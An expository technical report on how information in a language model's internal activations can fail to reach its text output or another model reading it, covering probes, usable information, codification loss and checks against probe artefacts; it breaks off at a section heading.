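# The gap between what language models represent internally and what they say, and how it is measured

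## From internal state to words: the path and where information can drop out

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes with long lists of numbers and produces an answer one small piece at a time. Researchers can record these numbers and compare them with the answer, and they often find that the numbers contain information the answer leaves out or contradicts. For instance, a model may get a factual question wrong even though a simple classifier can pick out the right answer from those numbers.

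People who check a model's work mostly read its words, so they miss whatever the words leave out. Other models miss it too, because many AI systems now pass a job through several models in turn, with each writing instructions or a summary for the next.

### One question on its way through a model

A language model given the question "What is the capital of Australia?" first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and each vector has 4,096 entries.

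The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. At each token position a layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the result back:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell,\ \text{earlier positions})$$

An *activation* is the vector at one layer for one token position. The *residual stream* is the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. By the upper layers, the vector at the end of the question can reflect both "capital" and "Australia", along with anything the layers have retrieved about the pair.

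After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, and these scores are the *logits*. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. When $T$ is near zero, the program always picks the token with the highest logit. At $T = 1$, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3 at $T = 1$, it answers Sydney in about three runs out of ten at that temperature, but always answers Canberra when $T$ is near zero.

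The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Within a single answer, the model can use the activations it computed at earlier positions as well as the text, but the reader receives only the text.

### Where information drops out

Information can go missing between the activations and the logits, between the logits and the text, and between the text and the reader's understanding.

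The final matrix multiplication turns 4,096 numbers into 128,000 and discards almost no information, so most of the first of these losses has other causes. Later layers may overwrite information that a middle layer held, or the final vector may carry that information in a form that barely changes the scores of the relevant words.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this stretch of the path with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about entities that occur exactly once in that text. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right answer 54% of the time. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations, gave the correct answers an average score of 84%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had stored the facts but failed to retrieve them.

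The 30-point difference does not directly measure the loss, because the two scores have different baselines. Guessing among four options yields 25% accuracy, while the probe was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so its neutral score is around 50%. The probe score is also averaged only over correct answers, so it does not show how highly the probe scored the wrong ones. Ye and colleagues warn that the absolute values are not comparable and instead compare how each measure ranks the test conditions. By that comparison, the gap narrows as models grow. It reverses for the 32-billion-parameter model on academic material from the training text, where accuracy ranks first among the conditions and the probe score ranks 23rd.

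When a token is chosen from the logits, the text records only that token and loses the rest of the distribution. The answer "Canberra" reads the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, far fewer than the 65,536 bits needed to store a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each. The larger figure measures storage rather than information, and much of the vector may be redundant or may be used for later words.

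Random sampling also adds noise to a model's answers. Ye and colleagues drew eleven answers to each question, ten of them at a temperature of one. The 7-billion-parameter model's most common answer made up an average of 93% of the draws for frequently mentioned entities and 74% for entities mentioned once. According to *RELISH* (2026), a paper on predicting numerical quantities, token-by-token generation may similarly garble a number's digits even when the model's internal state encodes the value accurately.

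Information can be lost between the text and the reader even if the model has done nothing wrong. If it answers "the Bush Capital", a reader who knows the nickname learns that the capital is Canberra, and a reader who doesn't learns very little. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's performance (its score against a labelled dataset) from *articulability* (how much of a concept one party can convey to another in words). Articulability depends partly on what the two parties already share. The paper gives the example of a model that grades another model's work against a rubric. The grader may understand the rubric, but the model that receives the grades may still fail to work out what the grader wants.

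These steps describe a single pass from question to reader, and experiments do not always isolate one of them. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested grammar in 101 languages. In one test they checked whether a model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a faulty copy of it. In another they showed the model both sentences and asked which was correct. Across the largest instruction-trained models of six families, accuracy averaged 78.3% by probability and 69.6% by question. The question is new input that produces new activations, and answering it also requires following instructions, so this gap does not isolate a loss between logits and text. One of the six, Gemma 4, was more accurate when asked (82%) than by probability (76%).

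### Codification: what it costs to put knowledge into words

Philosophers and economists have studied a similar loss in people. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and this kind of knowledge is called *tacit*. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how. Most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd, but any description they give would also fit many other people. Polanyi argued that we rely on particulars, such as small muscular movements or the position of the eyes, while attending to the whole they make up, and that attending to the particulars themselves disrupts the performance.

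Two more of Polanyi's points apply to models. First, an outsider can sometimes discover what a performer cannot tell. Motion studies, for example, identify some of the movements in a skill, though never all of them. A probe can similarly identify some of what a model represents but does not express in its output. Second, instruction always leaves a gap that the pupil must work intelligently to bridge, and Polanyi argues that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. On this view, what a message conveys depends on the receiver's effort as well as the sender's.

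Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, studied this problem in companies. They distinguish information, such as who knows what, from know-how, such as how to organize a research team. They argue that firms exist because firms share and transfer such knowledge better than markets do. Much of this knowledge lies in how members regularly cooperate, so a company cannot change its skills simply by hiring new people.

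Economists use *codification* to mean putting knowledge into a form that people can record and pass on. David and Foray (2001), in *Economic Fundamentals of the Knowledge Society*, describe it as a reduction of knowledge to information, in which some meaning almost certainly changes and some is probably lost. A user's manual makes it easier for a technician to learn how to run a machine, but it does not supply that knowledge by itself. How much it helps depends on what the technician has already learned about similar machines.

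Writing the manual is also costly. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divide codification into building a model of the subject, creating a language for it and writing the messages. The model and the language are mostly upfront costs, and each message after that is fairly cheap. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, built their analysis around the *codebook*, the shared dictionary that a reader needs to decode a message. A text that is clear to one reader can therefore be incomprehensible to another who lacks the codebook. Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* that a group may know its codebook so well that nobody consults it any more, and an outsider then mistakes codified knowledge for tacit knowledge.

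The economists and Polanyi disagree about whether all the knowledge lost in codification could be written down if someone paid for it. For Cowan and colleagues, the decision to write something down depends on costs and benefits, and nobody has yet paid to codify much of the knowledge that is supposedly tacit. They set aside knowledge that no one could articulate because, as Bartholomaei (2005) explains in *To Know is to Be*, economists have no decision to study where codification is impossible. Steinmueller (2022), in *Economics of knowledge codification*, adds that the boundary between tacit and codified knowledge shifts as the technologies of codification change. Polanyi thought that every explicit statement depends on tacit understanding, so some knowledge would always remain tacit however much was written down. Kimble leans towards Polanyi's view and doubts that anyone can separate the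 knowledge to codify from the knowledge to leave tacit, since a skilled performance needs both at once.

One can test this with language models. If a longer message, a better-chosen one or a more capable reader reduces the loss, the loss came from how the message was written or read. If the loss levels off despite these changes, it looks more like a limit, at least for those models. Spangher and colleagues report both patterns among about 1,200 concepts.

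### When one AI component writes for another

Suppose one model reads a large body of code and writes a brief for a second model, which makes the changes. The first model has computed activations for every token it read, but the second gets perhaps a page of text. The first has to choose what to include without knowing exactly what the second will need, and the second has to rebuild the rest from what it already has. Codifying knowledge takes people a lot of effort under the same conditions.

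If the sender and receiver are copies of the same model, they have the same general skills and command of the language, so they share a codebook about as fully as they could. In Kogut and Zander's terms, the receiver has the sender's know-how but lacks the information the sender worked out during this job.

The comparison with people is weakest when it comes to copying internal states. A firm can't copy a worker's state of mind into a colleague, so it has to rely on manuals, apprenticeships and conversation. An engineer with access to a model can save its activations, examine them, and load them into another copy, so having models communicate in words is partly a design choice.

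*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) compares passing a chess engine's state to a language model as text with passing it as vectors that take the place of words. With the same engine, language model and training recipe, the text version did worse on all six tasks. The gap was smallest when the language model had to imitate moves, because a short list of the engine's best moves is already close to the answer. On the Interest task, for which the engine's state has no faithful equivalent in text, a 14-billion-parameter model given text scored 8, while a 4-billion-parameter model given vectors scored 38. The disadvantage of text may well be smaller between two language models, since a chess engine's state is not close to language. Vectors also help only if the receiving model can use them, and different models arrange their activations differently.

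The cyclist analogy is also weak because a cyclist shows her knowledge by using it to stay upright. Finding a fact in an activation shows only that the probe can extract it, and the model may never use it.

### Several names, several quantities

These losses have no common name, so this report uses *codification loss* as an umbrella term for information that is usable in the sender's internal state but that the receiver cannot recover from the sender's words. The term covers findings published as "hidden knowledge", an "expression gap", an "inarticulate gap" or a "limit of articulation", which are related but distinct quantities.

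Two more papers compare internal signals with stated answers in very different ways. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether Llama 3.1 8B can classify the capabilities that a user's query calls for. Probes got all three labels right for 94% of queries, while the model's stated classification, after four worked examples, did so for 68%. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) studies something like the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure of knowing a name but cannot produce it. The models' own ratings of what they knew, from 0 to 100, predicted their failures no better than chance. Signals computed inside the models did better, but the failure rate of five other models on the same item was a better predictor than any probe, which suggests that a probe may partly be detecting how hard the item is.

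| Name | Source | What the authors compare |
|---|---|---|
| Expression gap | Ye and colleagues | Probe scores and the accuracy of sampled answers |
| Representation-to-verbalization gap | *Structured but Silent* | Probe accuracy and the accuracy of stated labels |
| Availability without accessibility | *Knowing Without Naming* | Computed signals of failure and the model's stated rating |
| Verbalization gap | *RELISH* | A quantity encoded internally and the digits the model writes |
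| Inarticulate gap | Chen and Jumelet | Sentence probabilities and answers to a direct question |
| Articulation upper bound | Spangher and colleagues | A sender's labels and those a receiver's reconstruction of its prompt produces |
| Verbalization debt | *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* | A receiver's results with vectors and with text |

Chen and Jumelet do not examine activations, and Spangher and colleagues start from the labels a sender produces rather than its internal state. The first four comparisons in the table stop at the text, without a receiver. Only the verbalization debt runs from a sender's internal state to a receiver's results, but it is measured as a task score, not as the amount of information missing from the words.

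## Defining the loss in bits

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a way to measure these losses as information, counted in bits. Information here means a reduction in uncertainty.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of an unknown quantity $Y$ is the average number of bits that the best possible code takes to report its value:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

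A yes/no question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question with four equally likely answers has 2 bits. If the answer is yes 95% of the time, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, because guessing yes is nearly always right.

Seeing a signal $X$ usually leaves less uncertainty about $Y$. The conditional entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains, and the mutual information is the reduction:

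$$I(Y;X) = \mathrm{Ent}(Y) - \mathrm{Ent}(Y \mid X)$$

This is zero if the signal is independent of $Y$, and it equals the entropy of $Y$ if the signal determines $Y$.

When one model writes to another model or to a person, information passes along a chain:

$$S \to H \to M \to \text{receiver}$$

$S$ is the source (the text the sender reads), $H$ is the sender's internal state and $M$ is its message. If the message depends on the source only through the state, the *data-processing inequality* holds:

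$$I(S;M) \le I(S;H)$$

Processing a signal can lose information about the source but can never add any. This holds even when the model chooses tokens at random, since the random draws are unrelated to the source. For the rule to apply, $H$ has to include every activation that the model used to write the message. If a researcher records only one vector, the message may well contain information that the vector lacks.

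### Why the plain measure misleads

Defining the loss as $I(S;H) - I(S;M)$ can overstate it, because the difference includes information that the question didn't call for. Suppose a model reads a 300-page lease and correctly answers "yes" when a tenant asks whether subletting is allowed. The state still holds most of the lease, while the answer carries at most one bit about it. The difference is very large, even though the tenant has learned everything he asked for.

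The state holds nearly all of what the model read. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a model of the usual design starts with random weights, the probability that two different prompts produce the same vector at the last token position is zero, and ordinary training keeps it at zero. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no such collisions. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

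Nikolaou and colleagues then built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the activations at every position. The last vector alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave efficient recovery from that vector to future work.

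The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports experiments that produced no collisions when activations were rounded to 8 bits and a small number when they were rounded to 4. The prompts that were hardest to tell apart also became harder to separate as they grew longer. In practice, the state preserves its input very well but not perfectly.

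Asking about one fact $Y$ instead of the whole source doesn't solve the problem. A model computes its activations from the prompt and its weights, and the weights are the same for every prompt. By the data-processing inequality, the activations therefore can't hold more information about $Y$ than the prompt does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument about BERT, an earlier language model that researchers were probing for knowledge of grammar. If every sentence produces different activations, one can in principle get the sentence back from them, so the inequality holds in both directions:

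$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;H) \ge I(Y;S)$$

BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, so Pimentel and colleagues asked whether it made sense to look for grammar in them.

The result is even stranger for factual questions. "What is the capital of Australia?" always has the same answer, so by this measure the question already contains the answer. Mutual information assumes an observer who knows how questions and answers are related and can compute anything from them. The model's knowledge adds nothing for that observer, even though it would be very useful to someone who has never heard of Canberra.

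### Usable information

Mutual information does not account for the computation needed to extract information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an army that intercepts an opponent's encrypted plans. The messages have high mutual information with the plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an army without the key cannot use that information.

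Xu, Zhao and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, a set of predictors that the observer is able to use. This might be all linear classifiers, or all the versions of one neural network that training could produce. Each predictor $f$ reads a signal $x$ and gives every possible value of $Y$ a probability. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family:

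$$\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the true value $y$. *Usable information* is the improvement over the best prediction from a blank input $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a narrower family, it can be much smaller. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form, so its total information is high but its usable information is low.

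The quantity is also fairly easy to estimate. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) train one model on signals with their labels and another on blank inputs with the same labels. They then compare the probabilities the two models give to the correct labels of new cases. Guessing scores zero bits regardless of the number of options, which removes one problem with comparing raw accuracies.

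The estimate depends on a predictor's confidence as well as its accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept training four models on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The models became less sure of correct answers long before they began to give wrong ones, so by the tenth pass through the data, the usable information on new cases had fallen to its lowest point while accuracy had slipped only slightly.

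Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues regard this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that it is not one, because processing makes existing information easier to use but creates no new information. The disagreement is mostly about wording. On either account, the inequality does not guarantee that a message holds less usable information than the internal state that produced it.

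The distinction also helps reconcile the proof that the input survives with an apparently conflicting result. Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, trained linear decoders to recover the input tokens from a model's activations. In models that read only from left to right, such as Llama, recovery improved through the earlier layers and then declined in the late ones. Wang and colleagues call this decline "forgetting". But successful recovery only puts a lower bound on mutual information, so the late layers may still hold the information in a form that a linear decoder can't read.

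### The loss and a worked example

The codification loss for a fact $Y$ is the usable information in the state minus the usable information in the message:

$$L(Y) = I_{\text{probe}}(H \to Y) - I_{\text{receiver}}(M \to Y)$$

The first term depends on the *probe class*, which is the set of classifiers a researcher allows when training a probe. The second term depends on how the receiver reads. Both terms must concern the same fact and the same cases. The two scores that Ye and colleagues report for OLMo 2 have different baselines and don't meet this condition.

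*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a subtraction of the same form. It tests whether the first step of a model's written reasoning already reveals that the final answer will be wrong. One classifier uses the activations from that step, and another uses its text. The measure is the first classifier's AUC minus the second's, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The activation classifier reached 0.787, against 0.5 for chance. The paper interprets a positive difference as information that is absent from the text. That is too strong, because the text classifier uses only weighted word counts, and a better classifier might find the information in the text.

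For a worked example in bits, take a fair yes/no fact. Suppose that errors are equally likely in both directions and that every predictor's confidence matches its accuracy. A predictor that is right with probability $p$ then has

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of usable information. Suppose a probe gets the fact right 95% of the time, the model's text gets it right 75% of the time, and the receiver misreads one answer in ten, whether or not the text is right. The receiver is correct after reading a right answer properly ($0.75 \times 0.9$) or misreading a wrong one ($0.25 \times 0.1$), which comes to 70%.

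| Source of the prediction | Right | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| Text, read without mistakes | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| Receiver's reading of the text | 70% | 0.12 bits |

The codification loss is 0.59 bits. Of this, 0.52 bits are lost between the state and the text and 0.07 between the text and the receiver, so even a perfect reader would recover only 0.07 bits.

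The probe's 0.71 bits is an average of gains and losses that differ greatly in size. When the probe assigns the truth a probability of 95%, it gains $\log_2(0.95/0.5)$, or 0.93 bits, over a blind guess. In the one case in twenty where it assigns the truth only 5%, it loses 3.32 bits. Because confident mistakes lose so many bits, a percentage point of accuracy is worth more bits near 100%. Falling from 75% to 70% accuracy loses 0.07 bits, while falling from 100% to 95% loses 0.29.

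A text that is right only 25% of the time carries 0.19 bits, as much as one that is right 75% of the time, if the reader knows to reverse it. A reader who trusts the text and gives a probability of 75% to whatever it states ends up 0.60 bits worse off on average than if he had never read it. The definition by Xu, Zhao and colleagues rules out such negative values because it requires that the observer be free to ignore a bad signal. A real receiver often can't tell which signals are bad, so its score should allow the second term to fall below zero. When that happens, the loss is larger than all the information the probe found.

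### When the loss is negative

The loss can also be negative, when the receiver gets more from the words than the probe gets from the activations. This can happen when a model works something out by writing. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in its written reasoning. In one task, the model counted through a list in writing to determine whether a digit appears an even or an odd number of times. The probe's accuracy stayed at around 50% until the last count, when it rose above 90%.

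Before the reasoning begins, the probe therefore finds about zero bits. If the reasoning is correct, someone who reads it to the end gets the full bit, and the loss is about −1. If the researcher records the state at the end of the reasoning, the probe can find the answer too, and the loss is close to zero. A reported loss therefore means little unless readers know when the researcher recorded the state.

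The digits in the prompt determined the answer, so the reasoning added no information in Shannon's sense. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a paradox. According to the classical theory, deterministic computation can't add information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from little more than the rules. Finzi and colleagues resolve the paradox, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues do, by making information depend on how much computation the observer can do.

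A negative loss can also come from a receiver who already knows a lot. In the model of communication that Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, use, a speaker and a listener share a context $C$. With $Y$ as the speaker's meaning and $M$ as the words, the uncertainty that the words leave has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(Y \mid M) = \mathrm{Ent}(Y \mid M, C) + I(Y; C \mid M)$$

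Knowing the context removes the second part but not the first. Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and his coworkers understand that they should bring him one. Someone who sees only the word can't be sure that it means this. Cheng and Cotterell prove that this uncertainty limits how often any reader without the context can recover the meaning, however much text that reader has learned from.

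A receiver that can already name the capital of Australia will answer correctly after any message or none, so its correct answer doesn't show that the message contained the information. The message's contribution is how much better the receiver does with it than without it, with the receiver's other information held fixed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines a conditional form of usable information that measures this improvement. Experiments on how much one model transmits to another need the same no-message baseline.

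The remaining cause of a negative loss is a weak probe. A stronger probe can fix this, but a sufficiently powerful one could reconstruct the prompt from the activations and solve the problem itself, and the "loss" would then include work that the sender never did. Measuring codification loss therefore requires a limit on the probe. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, but their goal is to estimate mutual information, where any probe gives only a lower bound and a better one gives a tighter bound. They also concluded that the field should turn to how easily one can extract information, and usable information is one way to measure that. Its value depends on the chosen probe class, so two losses are comparable only if they use the same class.

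### How much one vector can hold

People often argue that text must lose nearly everything in an activation because a token carries so few bits. One activation of Llama 3.1 8B takes 65,536 bits to store, roughly 3,900 times the 17 bits that one token can carry. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a smaller vector, 40,960 bits against about 15, and calls the result a "bandwidth gap" of about 2,700 to one.

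These ratios only compare storage. In the capacity formula in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), $m$ vectors can carry

$$m \cdot d_{\text{eff}} \cdot \log_2 B$$

bits, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of entries that have an effect and $B$ is the number of values that a reader can tell apart in each. If 1,000 entries matter and each has 16 distinguishable values, one vector carries 4,000 bits, however many the computer uses to store it.

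Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can recover from one vector. They froze the model's weights and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a chosen text from it. By the storage calculation, one vector for Llama 3.1 8B has room for about 3,900 tokens, but it held only up to 1,568 tokens of text from books, or 792 tokens of random words.

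The vector holds less random text because the model can't predict any of it. The model can predict many of the words in ordinary prose, so the vector has to supply only the rest. Kuratov and colleagues therefore measured how many bits the vector removed from the model's uncertainty. The reduction was about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words, so the limit depends on how hard a text is to predict, not on its length. Both figures are around 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits of storage.

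Even that estimate overstates what a receiver could use. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that Kuratov's test was too lenient because it gave the model the correct preceding text at every step. When the model had to continue from its own output, average accuracy on the 1,568-token texts dropped to 40%, because a mistake in the first word or two led to errors in the rest. They then lengthened each text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction. The model still reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens and about 4,400 bits.

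These vectors were of little use except for reciting the text. Adding one to the input lowered the model's scores on multiple-choice tests, even when the input also included the original text, and its performance collapsed almost completely when it had to write out answers. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that such a vector steers the model towards a particular sequence of words without storing meaning the model can use flexibly. Each vector was also optimized at length for a single text, which doesn't happen to ordinary activations.

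Evidence on ordinary activations is more indirect. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that converts activations into strings of zeros and ones and estimates their entropy. In Llama 3.2 1B, the entropy rose as the model read more text, then levelled off at a fixed value for each layer. This suggests a layer's activation has limited capacity, although the estimate depends on how well the binary code captures the activation.

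The other side of the ratio is also misleading, because a message usually has many tokens. A 500-token message can hold about 8,500 bits, more than Kuratov and colleagues could fit into one vector. Ordinary language uses this capacity inefficiently. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) studies the notes that AI agents keep for later use. An agent had to retain between 110 and 281 bits, which in theory fits into 7 to 17 tokens. Notes in plain English took about 20 tokens per item. A compact code took about half as many, but the model reading the notes decoded it less reliably.

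Many of the losses researchers measure involve too little information for limited capacity to explain them. A yes/no fact needs one bit, and a single token can carry 17. In the worked example, 0.52 bits are lost between the state and the text, even though the word "yes" or "no" could have conveyed the whole answer.

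## How a probe reads activations, and how to tell a finding from an artefact

The codification loss is calculated from a probe's score, so a score that is too high overstates the loss. A high score can mislead for several reasons, and each needs a different check.

### Training and testing a probe

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. They took sentences labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and ran each one through a model. They recorded the activation at a chosen layer at the final full stop, where it can reflect the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's activation at that position is a list of 4,096 numbers.

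They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations and labels:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\mu$ is the average activation of the training sentences. Training sets the 4,096 weights in $w$ so that true sentences get high probabilities and false ones low. The probe is called *linear* because it measures how far each activation lies along the direction defined by the weights. Some researchers instead use a small neural network, which can also detect more complicated patterns.

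The test has to use sentences that were not in the probe's training data, because a logistic regression with 4,096 weights can usually fit even random labels perfectly if it has fewer than about 4,000 examples. Poulis and colleagues report the AUC on the test sentences. An AUC of 0 means that the probe separates the two groups perfectly but with the labels reversed.

The choice of layer can also inflate the result. If a researcher tests a probe at all 32 layers and reports the best score, that score will be partly luck. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on models that decide whether to intervene, avoids this by using only the training data to choose the layer.

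### Probes that memorize

A probe can score well by memorizing which words go with which labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with ELMo, an early language model. The probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For comparison, the paper introduced a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorize them. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

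| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the large network could have got most of its score by memorizing. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

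The control score may depend on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method reached 74% accuracy on random labels. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether the probe accounts for all of the control accuracy.

Probes on language models now often classify whole answers or reasoning steps, so assigning each word a random label no longer makes sense as a control. The control has to match the shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will help the model find the answer. Activations from early positions succeed more often than those from late ones,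 so a probe could score well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes had a higher AUC than these controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how hard the labels are to learn. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice sends the labels in batches. She sends the first batch without any help from a probe, and then both of them train the same probe on it. She uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total number of bits is the *description length*:

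$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\ \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{batch } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

$n_1$ is the size of the first batch, $K$ is the number of possible labels and $B$ is the number of batches. Example $j$ has activation $h_j$ and label $y_j$, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on every batch before batch $b$. The first batch is 0.1% of the data. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early batches badly, which adds bits to the total.

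On ELMo's first layer, a neural network probe scored 97.5% on real labels and 91.9% on random ones. The description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels, was 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random labels still had a longer description length (302 kilobits against 173). Usable information measures only how well the trained probe predicts, whereas description length also reflects the training it needed.

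### Probes that read the wording

A selective probe may still have found the wrong property. In most lists of facts, truth correlates with other features of the sentences, and the probe learns whichever feature best predicts the labels. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe retesting some well-known truth probes whose training data contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

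Poulis and colleagues traced this failure to particular layers. At layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on other plain statements, but its AUC on negated ones was close to 0. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would behave like this, because a match makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement.

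Testing on new topics would not have caught this, because the new topics could all use plain sentences too. *Rift* (2026) trained lie detectors on three subjects, using 12 facts from each, and a detector trained on any one subject scored an AUC of 1.000 on the other two. But honest and false answers may have differed in form in the same way across all three subjects, and the paper warns that the detector may have learned that difference. A convincing test therefore needs new sentence structures as well as new topics.

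Researchers can also check how well the words alone predict the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to replace the activations with word counts, give rare words more weight and fit the same logistic regression. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described. Chance was 10%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 10.6%, but the word-count classifier reached 54.6%, only nine points below the best probe.

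The probes' advantage over text classifiers is easier to see when a query's wording points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* includes 220 such queries. Its probes correctly identified the label that the wording was meant to disguise 79% of the time, against about 62% for the stronger text classifiers. The probes got all three labels right for 60% of these queries.

Any probe looks good when compared with a weak text classifier. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses probes to predict later events in stories, and compares them with classifiers that use vectors from a separate text-embedding model. It cuts the text off at the exact character where it records the activation, so the probes and the classifiers are given the same amount of the story. The activations can't hold more information than the full prompt does, so if a probe does better, that shows only that the information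 was harder for those classifiers to extract.

### Another model's activations as a baseline

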